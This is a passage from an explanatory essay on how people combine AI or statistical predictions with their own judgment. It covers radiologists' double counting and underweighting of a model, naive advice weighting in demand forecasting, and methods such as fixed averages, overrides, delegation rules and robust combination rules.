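One mistake is double counting. Suppose half of the patients sent for an X-ray have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. The model also gives 80 per cent.

If the model's figure came from unrelated evidence, such as a blood test, the radiologist should multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But the model used the same X-ray, and its prediction may be based on the same shadow. If so, the prediction adds nothing and the right answer is still 80 per cent. The model and the radiologist often use partly different features of an image, in which case the right answer is usually somewhere between 80 and 94 per cent.

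Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the radiologists' readings overlapped with the model's. They looked separately at patients who had a condition, according to the panel, and patients who did not. Within each group, the radiologists' unaided probabilities were higher for patients with higher predictions from the model, so the two readings were not independent. But the overlap was incomplete. Among patients with similar predictions from the model, the radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition, so their readings contained information that the model's predictions did not.

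Economists call this kind of double counting "correlation neglect". Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) also study it in a theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their theory, the benefit of an AI recommendation depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. A very accurate model may therefore be of little use to someone who would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

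Double counting can also overwhelm side information. Suppose the patient with the shadow has no cough or fever, a history three times as common in patients without pneumonia as in patients with it. Counting the X-ray once gives odds of 4 to 3 in favour of pneumonia, or 57 per cent. Counting it twice gives 16 to 3, or 84 per cent. The radiologist has weighed the history correctly but given the X-ray too much weight.

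Treating a model's prediction as separate evidence can push a diagnosis in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and thinks that this patient has a 60 per cent chance of having it, while the model gives 30 per cent. She has already taken the shadow into account, so if the model usually gives a much higher figure for shadows of that sort, its prediction should reassure her. If she treats the 30 per cent as separate evidence, she will become more worried instead, because it is three times the average.

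This seems to have happened in the experiment. When the model's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists gave higher probabilities, on average, when they saw it than when they did not. The researchers estimated that someone who combined the information correctly would have given lower ones.

### Giving the model too little weight

The radiologists' other mistake was to give the model's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. A simplified form of the equation that Agarwal and colleagues used to measure this is

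final odds = M^b × H^d.

H is the odds the radiologist would have given without the model. M is the factor by which the prediction should change those odds, allowing for any overlap between the radiologist's reading and the model's. A prediction that should quadruple the odds has an M of 4. For someone who combines the information perfectly, b and d are both 1. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the model too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect.

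They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87. A prediction that should have quadrupled the odds therefore raised them by only about 43 per cent (4^0.26 ≈ 1.43).

The two mistakes can offset each other. In the pneumonia example, where the radiologist and the model both give 80 per cent because of the same shadow, these weights lead to odds of

4^0.26 × 4^0.87 ≈ 4.8,

or 83 per cent. That is very close to the correct 80 per cent, because the radiologist counts the shadow twice but gives the second count little weight. The low weight is more costly when the model has seen something that the radiologist has missed. If the radiologist finds nothing useful in the X-ray and stays at 50 per cent while the model correctly gives 5 per cent, the same weights bring her down only to 32 per cent.

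Giving the prediction too little weight could not by itself explain why predictions made some diagnoses worse. Someone who adjusts their forecast in the right direction, but by too little, still gets closer to the best available forecast. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a person's decisions cannot be worse on average with the prediction than without it, provided the person gives their own information its proper weight. The worse diagnoses therefore suggest that people were also double counting information.

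To test this further, the researchers compared three versions of the equation. The version in which radiologists treated the model's prediction as independent of their own reading fitted the data much better than the two that allowed for overlap. The researchers had not publicly registered their method for this comparison in advance. The size of the weights also depends on the version, and b was 0.49 in one of the other two. But in all three, radiologists gave the model much less weight than their own opinion.

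Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the radiologists' assessments by the effect double counting should have on them. The last row of the table is the average of the other rows, weighted by their shares.

| Effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of assessments | Actual change in error | Change with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the diagnosis the right way, and not too far | 24.7% | −.111 | −.238 |
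| Moves it the right way, but possibly too far | 53.8% | +.033 | −.009 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 21.5% | +.043 | −.083 |
| All assessments | 100% | about 0 | about −.08 |

The large gain in the first row almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the other two rows, which cover three quarters of the assessments. Perfect use of the predictions would have reduced the average error by about .08, several times the improvement from the patient's history. That figure relies on a statistical estimate of perfect use, so it is less certain than the actual changes.

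The radiology experiment does not show why people give models so little weight, which may be because they doubt the model or because they are too sure of themselves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people check facts with the help of AI predictions. They found that overconfidence in one's own judgment explained more of the underuse of AI predictions than a lack of confidence in the AI did. If that also holds for radiologists, showing them more evidence of the model's accuracy would leave much of the problem in place.

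### Who should read which X-ray

Since the radiologists used the predictions badly, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a hospital would do better to divide the cases. They considered a rule that uses the model's prediction to assign each case to the model alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. A radiologist's time cost $10 per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. The figures are for cloudy areas in the lungs.

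The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the model depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If that cost is below $100, the model should decide almost every case alone, because the radiologist's time costs more than it is worth. If it is very high, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, usually without seeing the model's prediction. The rule that minimised diagnostic losses would also save about $5 per patient in radiologists' time, compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray.

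The answer would be quite different if radiologists combined the information perfectly. Even with a missed diagnosis costing $10,000, 21 per cent of cases would be left to the model alone, because its prediction would settle them whatever the radiologist thought. Radiologists would handle the rest and always see the prediction. The case for keeping predictions from them therefore depends on their mistakes in combining the information, which training might correct, though the experiment did not test this.

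In their fact-checking study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recommend a slightly different policy, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the others after seeing its prediction. But they found that showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases between people and the AI.

Both rules use only the model's prediction to choose who decides. They would work badly for Professor X, because the cinema equation predicts with high confidence that he will go, so the decision would be left to the equation and nobody would ask the doctor. The patient histories that the radiologists read seldom contained anything as decisive as a broken leg. If they often had, the gain from reading them would probably have been larger.

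The exact split also depends on the model used, which dates from 2019. A more accurate model would probably give fewer probabilities in the middle range, where the predictions did most harm, and so could decide more cases alone. A model that also read the patient's notes would have some of the information that only the radiologists had. Neither change would necessarily stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice, and a model that read the notes would give them more to double count because it would share more of their evidence.

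### The same weight in every case

In the radiology experiment, most patients had a history that helped a little, but in many jobs useful side information comes only occasionally. A sales forecaster may have no extra information about most products, then learn that one is about to appear on television. She should follow the model closely for the others and depart from it for that one.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, expected people to take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, using about the same weight every time. They call this naïve advice weighting. In an online experiment, participants saw an algorithm's predictions while forecasting demand for 20 products. They tended to use constant weights, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

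An invented example shows how giving one's own forecast the same weight every time causes mistakes in both directions. An algorithm correctly predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas in an ordinary week, while the manager's own forecasts tend to be 20 too high. One week, she takes a school's order for 200 more, but the algorithm has no record of it. Suppose she always predicts the midpoint between the algorithm's forecast and her own. In an ordinary week she will typically predict 110, which is 10 too high. In the week of the school's order she will typically predict 210, which is 90 too low.

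| | Ordinary week | Week with the school's order |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 320 |
| Halfway between the two | 110 | 210 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus any known order | 100 | 300 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 300 |

In the ordinary week, she departs from the algorithm for no good reason and orders ten umbrellas too many. When the school places its order, she follows the algorithm too closely and runs out with 90 customers still to serve. Giving the algorithm a different constant weight would not fix both errors, because relying on it more would improve her orders in ordinary weeks but worsen them in the week of the school's order.

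Switching entirely to her own forecast in the special week would be much better than moving halfway towards it, but would still leave her with 20 umbrellas too many. She does best by adding only the school's order to the algorithm's forecast, because she is no better than the algorithm at forecasting ordinary sales.

Constant weighting would also lead to the wrong prediction in the broken-leg case. The equation gives Professor X a .90 chance of going to the cinema, and the sociologist, who has spoken to the doctor, thinks the chance is about .02. If he always gave the equation 60 per cent of the weight, his estimate would be .55, and he would still expect the professor to go.

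The harm from using a constant weight depends on what people average. The radiologists' equation also has constant weights, but it applies them to odds, where near certainty has a large effect on the result. Its weights of 0.26 for the model and 0.87 for one's own opinion would give Professor X about a 6 per cent chance of going. Someone who combines odds this way could get obvious broken-leg cases right and still misjudge ordinary ones. In demand forecasting, people average quantities, and a plain average gives no extra weight to a fact that is certain.

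People who give a model the same weight in every case will follow it too much when they have valuable information and too little when they don't. This could explain why people followed the algorithm too closely in some cases in the results on demand, while the radiologists reading X-rays gave the model too little weight. If valuable information is rare, following the model too little will be the more common mistake, though a single case of following it too much may do more harm.

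### Telling people what the model cannot see

People need to know which evidence the model has already used, both to avoid double counting it and to recognise when a fact of their own is new. In practice they often don't know this. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, cite interviews in which child-welfare hotline workers said they were unsure what information their tool had and wanted its display to make this clearer.

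In a second demand experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them. The shop manager in the example would learn from such a display that the algorithm uses past sales but has no information about special orders. Participants became better at deciding when and how far to depart from the algorithm's forecasts, and their prediction error fell by 25 per cent.

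In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop people from averaging at all. They encouraged participants to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for their private information, as in the fourth row of the umbrella table. This reduced the error by 34 per cent. The two reductions come from different experiments, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of which method is better.

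Holstein and colleagues had less success with house prices. They recruited 664 Americans through an online research platform and social media, including Facebook groups for home buyers and property investors. Each participant predicted the prices of 24 houses in Ames, Iowa, with the help of a model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, such as the year it was built, the type of heating and a rating of its condition. The model lacked some of these. Participants learned the actual price after each of the first 12 houses and received no feedback on the other 12.

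The experiment had three conditions. In the first, participants received no prompts about what the model lacked. In the second, training made them aware that the model lacked some of the facts. In the third, they also received reminders of the specific missing facts as they made their predictions. Participants who saw these reminders were more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgment.

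The reminders changed how people reached their answers but did not make the answers more accurate. People working with the model beat the model alone in all three conditions, including the one without reminders, so they were already making some use of the extra facts. That people seem to be thinking harder is therefore not good evidence that such a display improves their accuracy.

The effect also depended on experience. Among people who had spent less time looking at houses for sale, the training about missing facts reduced accuracy. Reminders of the specific facts lessened this harm. A general warning may have led these participants to distrust the model everywhere, while the reminders may have shown them which facts to consider. Holstein and colleagues measured experience only by asking people how much time they had spent browsing homes, which is a loose measure of how well someone can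 value a home.

Both teams told people what the model used or lacked, but only one found a clear improvement in accuracy. The tasks differed in many ways, so the experiments cannot show why. The demand forecasters may have had a better idea of what their private information implied. A person may learn that a model ignores the type of heating and still not know how much gas heating adds to the price of a house in Iowa. In the earlier experiment with photographs, Hemmer and colleagues told all their participants that the model had not seen the photographs, so the results can't show how much the explanation helped.

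## Ways of combining the model with what the person knows

In most of these experiments, participants mentally combined the model's prediction with their own knowledge, often badly. An organisation can instead choose a method for combining them beforehand.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed average | The model's forecast and the person's | A number between the two |
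| Override at high confidence | Both forecasts, and how sure the person is | The model's forecast, unless the person is sure enough |
| Judgment or fact as a feature | The model's usual inputs and what the person reports | A new forecast from the model |
| Permitted reasons | The model's forecast and a reason from an agreed list | The model's forecast, unless a listed reason applies |
| Delegation | The features of the case | A decision by the model or by the person |
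| Robust rule | Both forecasts, and cautious assumptions about their quality | One forecast, adjusted only as far as is safe |

### A fixed average

The simplest method is to average the two forecasts. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) tested combinations of models' and managers' forecasts in five business situations, and in all five the combination did better than either alone. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in results than the better of the two, a gain of 16 per cent. *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products* describes the setting as catalogue fashion sales, where giving the buyer and the model equal weight improved on the buyers' predictions of demand.

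Averaging helps because errors partly cancel. Let m be the model's mean squared error, h the manager's, and c the covariance between their errors, which is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction. The mean squared error of the midpoint is

(m + h + 2c) / 4.

Suppose the model's mean squared error is 100, the person's is 160, and c is the average product of their errors. If the errors are unrelated, c is 0 and averaging the two predictions gives a mean squared error of 65, much lower than the model's. If c is 100, the result is 115, which is worse than using the model alone. With these figures, averaging is more accurate than the model only if c is below 70.

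A fixed average also prevents people from choosing the weights case by case. In *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, Lawrence and colleagues (1986) had two groups of people forecast 68 monthly series in a laboratory. The researchers then combined these forecasts with one another and with a statistical method that gives more weight to recent months. Combined forecasts were more accurate than single ones, especially for the near future and for series that were easy to predict. Averaging people's forecasts worked far better than combining them by judgment. But the participants probably had little other information about the series, so this is mainly evidence that averaging reduces inconsistency.

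An average with fixed weights works badly in a broken-leg case. The equation gives Professor X a .90 chance of going out, the sociologist gives him .02, and the midpoint is .46. That is just low enough to predict that he will stay at home, but a friend using it to decide whether to wait in the foyer would think the chances were nearly even. Averaging the log odds with equal weights helps only a little, giving .30.

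The method is best for repeated numerical forecasts where the person usually knows a little that the model doesn't, and nobody can say beforehand when that knowledge will matter.

### Overrides at high confidence

Meehl's 1957 paper suggests a method for making exceptions to the formula in cases like Professor X's. When a person disagrees with the formula, they write down how sure they are, and their prediction replaces the formula's only if their confidence is above a set level, such as 90 per cent. Somebody keeps a record of how often each person's overrides turn out to be right. The sociologist with the doctor's report would easily exceed that level, but the clinician who was 60 per cent sure that Jones had a problem with mother-figures would not.

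The danger is that people can be certain but wrong. In the fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, participants judged whether statements were true while seeing an AI's assessment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16 per cent were false. These figures include statements on which the AI agreed with them, so participants were probably wrong more often when they were certain and the AI disagreed.

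Paying people to be honest does not remove this problem. The payments in that study were designed so that participants would expect to earn the most by reporting their real beliefs, so many of them must have been sincerely overconfident.

A supervisor can correct for this by keeping a record for each officer, which can show, for example, that one officer is right about 70 per cent of the time when "certain". But the record grows slowly. Suppose an officer was right in 14 of 20 overrides. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in 17. At the Quebec officers' override rate of about 4 per cent, it would take around 500 assessments to collect those 20 overrides. In settings such as bail, where the decision can prevent the outcome from being observed, some of the 20 could never be marked right or wrong.

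People are also unlikely to keep such records unprompted. Dawes and colleagues doubt that many clinical psychologists go back years later to check whether their predictions about clients were right. Those who rely on memory may come to believe they knew the outcome all along.

The method therefore suits jobs such as sales forecasting, where people often disagree with the model and soon see the outcome. When overrides are rare, supervisors can do little but examine the reason for each one.

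### The judgment or the fact as a feature

Dawes and colleagues preferred to improve the formula by adding whatever clinicians think it lacks, even an overall impression such as how much an interviewer liked the interviewee. The formula then weights each addition by how well it helped predict outcomes in past cases, so an impression that didn't help gets a weight close to zero.

They contrast this with the psychologist Kleinmuntz's 1990 advice to combine our heads with our models. They instead "urge that people use their heads to improve their models".

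The case of Professor X is a good argument for Kleinmuntz's side, because the sociologist has no past cases from which to estimate a weight for broken legs. Dawes and colleagues see little reason to endorse a judgment about one person that is unrelated to judgments about anyone else. They note that even experts who claim to rely on pure intuition defend it by citing experience with similar people. But the sociologist's judgment meets that standard, because it draws on what he knows about immobilised people in general.

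Adding a single column for exceptions of every kind can give a formula some of this flexibility. In the earlier example of 100 rare facts, 15,000 records contained only about 30 instances of each fact, but about 2,700 people had at least one. If staff marked that something unusual might keep a person at home, there would be plenty of cases for estimating the column's weight. But that weight would be an average over broken legs, lost wallets and visiting aunts, so it would be far too small for a broken leg.

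It helps to ask people how much they think the algorithm should change its forecast because of information it does not use. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking for this figure, which they call a "private information adjustment", and giving it to the algorithm as an input. People are more usually asked for their own complete forecast.

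At the umbrella shop, the manager would give the algorithm an adjustment of +200 for the week of the school's order. If she gave a complete forecast instead, her number would also include her mistakes about ordinary sales.

Suppose that in most weeks her private information justifies a change of around 10 umbrellas up or down, a variance of 100. She misjudges its effect by around 5, a variance of 25, and misreads the ordinary sales figures by around 20, a variance of 400. If these errors are independent, the share of the avoidable error that the algorithm can remove is

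adjustment only: 100 / (100 + 25) = 80 per cent
complete forecast: 100 / (100 + 25 + 400) ≈ 19 per cent.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and their experiments with students and online workers support this. The two questions work equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster. The advantage also shrinks when people make random errors in using their private information, because both answers then contain those errors.

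The algorithm can still mishandle an exceptional fact. With the figures above, the best weight for her adjustments is 0.8, because they are usually a little unreliable. The same weight reduces the school's 200 umbrellas to 160, which leaves 40 customers without one. If she works this out, she may enter 250 next time to get 200. Agarwal and colleagues mention such exaggeration as a risk in any system that combines people's judgments with an AI's. A separate field for confirmed orders would avoid the problem, since the algorithm could add those in full.

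Weights can also become outdated. Dawes and colleagues suggest marking each case as before or after a suspected change, then testing whether the best weights differ between the two periods. A hospital that changed its rules on how often nurses take readings could use this test to check whether extra readings were still a sign of worry.

Entering a person's judgment into the model as a feature works best when the same kind of information comes up often and somebody records the outcomes, and worst for a fact that has never come up before.

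### A short list of permitted reasons

An organisation can also allow overrides only for reasons agreed beforehand. Staff log the reason for each override, and somebody later compares the outcomes with the formula's forecasts. Meehl's four differences are useful for deciding which reasons to allow. A good reason is a fact that others can check. Its effect is strong and familiar, and does not vary much from person to person or depend on a disputed theory.

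Suppose a lender has made loans to all the applicants below, and its formula gave each of them a 10 per cent risk of default.

| Logged reason | Loans | Defaults the formula predicts | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest customer has gone bankrupt | 60 | 6 | 21 |
| Applicant seemed evasive | 80 | 8 | 9 |

The bankruptcies added a great deal to the forecast, and with 60 cases the lender could consider making them a feature of the model. The impression of evasiveness added almost nothing, so the lender should remove it from the list.

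The check works only if the lender sees what happens to such loans. If staff refuse every applicant whose main customer has failed, the last column stays empty. Staff therefore need to log a listed reason whenever they notice one, even when they approve the loan, and the lender may have to approve a few borderline applicants to learn how their loans turn out.

Staff also have to log the reason before the outcome is known. Dawes and colleagues point out that people who know how a case ended can usually find something in its history that seems to explain the result. They rarely notice how often the same history led to a different result. Staff can see those other results if the log includes every case with a given reason.

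A list of accepted reasons for overriding the model will always be incomplete. No sociologist would have listed "broken leg" as a reason for missing a film, although he might have listed "unable to leave the house". Broad categories like this cover facts that nobody foresaw and include enough cases to check. But if a category is as broad as "special circumstances", staff can use it for any hunch, and its results will mix those of good and bad reasons.

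A list also cannot make people use good information. The low-skill bail judges could see the aggravating factors but gave them too little weight. This method is most useful where people override the model too freely and the good reasons for doing so are of a few familiar kinds.

### Sending each case to the model or the person

Under delegation, a rule assigns each case to either the person or the model, so nobody combines two forecasts. A simple rule gives people the cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. This wastes their time if they are no better than the model on those cases, so a method called learning to defer also uses records of the person's past decisions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) cites *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) for this method.

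The basic idea is to give a case with features X to the person if

E[l_H | X] < E[l_AI | X],

where l_H and l_AI are the person's and the model's losses on a single case. The rule never receives the person's side information, but that information affects it indirectly, by lowering the person's past losses. If merchants often know why demand for new products is about to rise, for example, their record on new products will be better than the model's, and the rule will assign new products to them.

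Such a rule can identify the kinds of cases in which people tend to have information the model lacks, but not the individual case in which somebody has just heard something relevant. Professor X has the same features as 999 other people with a score of .90, so a rule based on those features has to treat them all alike.

Suppose the rule sends all 1,000 cases to the sociologist, who knows about the ten people who are immobilised. If he follows the equation for everyone else, he prevents ten errors, one for every 100 cases he reviews. If he also makes exceptions for no good reason, he will be wrong about 10 times in 11, because 900 of the other 990 people go. Thirteen such exceptions would be enough to cancel the benefit. A rule trained on his record would then correctly send all 1,000 cases to the equation, including Professor X's.

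Alur and colleagues use human judgment only for cases that a set of models can't distinguish but people can. But their method also selects groups of cases by features, so someone has to collect an opinion on every case in a group to benefit from what a person knows about one of them.

An organisation can reduce this blind spot by letting people take a case back from the model when they learn something decisive, and having them log the reason. It could also ask everyone an open question and use the answers in the delegation rule. Checking cases at random is less promising because, if ten people in 1,000 are immobilised, a reviewer would have to check about 300 cases to expect to find three of them.

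### Delegation in the fact-checking study

Agarwal and colleagues tested delegation using statements based on Wikipedia, 65 per cent of which were true. They used GPT-4o and adjusted its assessments so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements it rated 70 per cent likely to be true were true. GPT-4o had no internet access, while the participants could search the web and used outside sources for 64 per cent of statements.

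In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's assessment. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone. People were right 62 per cent of the time when the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, but they would have done better by copying the AI when it gave less than 33 per cent or more than 69 per cent.

The researchers used these results to design several policies and tested them on new participants.

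| Policy | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its assessment | 74.9% |

Delegation was the only approach that beat the AI alone, by 1.6 percentage points at best. Showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain statements made no clear difference. The researchers also estimated how well a formula could do with both the AI's assessments and people's own stated probabilities. Delegation did about as well, so using human judgments as an input to the formula would have added little in this task.

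As in the radiology experiment, withholding some cases from people compensated for their mistakes in combining information, and perfectly rational participants would not have needed this help.

Among statements that the AI rates 90 per cent likely to be true, one in ten is false, and under delegation nobody looks for the evidence that would show which. Giving people those cases may not help much either. In the first stage, they spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it put the probability at 50 per cent. The researchers estimate that this had only a small effect on the quality of people's information, but the loss could be greater in a job where a decisive fact takes longer to find.

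The thresholds of 33 and 69 per cent apply to this AI and these participants. A model that could search the web would have much of the information that only people had here, so it would probably leave fewer cases to people.

### When past results do not show whom to trust

Thresholds like these come from past cases with known answers. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that researchers can also measure complementarity only afterwards. A hospital may find that doctors and a model together made fewer errors last year than either alone, but a doctor cannot tell from that result whether to believe the model or herself today. Calculating the measure for her current case would require the correct answer, and if she had that she would not need a prediction.

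They add that the measure leaves out the size of the improvement and the effort it takes. A team can also do better overall but worse for some group of patients. Last year's result may no longer hold after the model is updated or doctors change how they use it.

Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a procedure is reliable. This evidence could help a patient or a manager decide whether to accept a hospital's predictions in general. Because their claim is about the procedure, it does not settle whether the person or the model is right in a particular case.

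The objection is sound for complementarity as a score, but weaker for the methods in this section. A delegation rule comes from old data, but it still assigns today's case to the person or the model. A broken leg is also a reason to reject the model's prediction in today's case. The point about model updates is more serious, because a new version can make every weight and threshold out of date at once.

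Byun and Wilder study what a person can safely do when she does not know how good an AI is. In their main model, she knows how accurate her own forecasts are. She can also see how closely the AI's forecasts resemble hers, because forecasts are easy to get. But she has too few known outcomes to tell how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. A scientist is in this position when she asks a language model to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

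Byun and Wilder look for a rule that has no higher average error than her own forecasts for any quality of AI she considers possible, and a lower one for at least one. Their rule is

final forecast = her forecast + b × r,

where r is the part of the AI's forecast that hers does not already predict, and b is a weight small enough to be safe with the worst AI she considers possible.

Such a rule exists only under certain conditions. Let δ be the lowest covariance she thinks possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ the highest she thinks possible between the AI's errors and her own. Let R² be the share of the variation in outcomes that her own forecasts explain. If her forecasts are correctly scaled, the condition is equivalent to

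γ < δ × (1 − R²).

The condition always holds if the AI is at all informative and its errors are unrelated or opposite to hers. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the requirement depends on how good she is. Suppose outcomes have a variance of 1 and δ is 0.4. Then γ must be below 0.24 if she explains 40 per cent of the variation, and below 0.10 if she explains 75 per cent. A better forecaster therefore has to be surer that the AI does not share her errors. If she knew the AI's exact quality, any new information in its forecasts would help her, whatever the overlap.

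For yes-or-no decisions, Byun and Wilder's rule is to keep the person's choice unless cautious estimates of the probability clearly favour the opposite one.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The reported correlation between the errors was .96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and .22 in forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. They also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Telling it to reason as a contrarian reduced the correlation to .50 on ForecastBench and to −.34 for the experiments. The other instructions raised it slightly on ForecastBench and lowered it slightly for the experiments. Of 12 combinations of instruction and task, only the contrarian forecasts of the experiments had a negative correlation with people's errors. Combining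 those with people's forecasts gave an error 6.5 per cent lower than that of people's rescaled forecasts. Rescaling alone had halved people's error, so the AI's contribution was small by comparison.

The same algebra applies when the roles are reversed, as when a hospital knows its model's accuracy from thousands of cases but has no record for a new nurse. A safe rule would then move the model's forecast slightly towards hers. But the weight would be the same for every patient, so the rule would suit a broken leg even less than a plain average does. If it moved the forecast a tenth of the way towards the person's, Professor X's chance of going to the cinema would fall only from .90 to about .81. The sociologist doesn't need to be this cautious, because he knows how reliable a doctor's report of a broken leg is.
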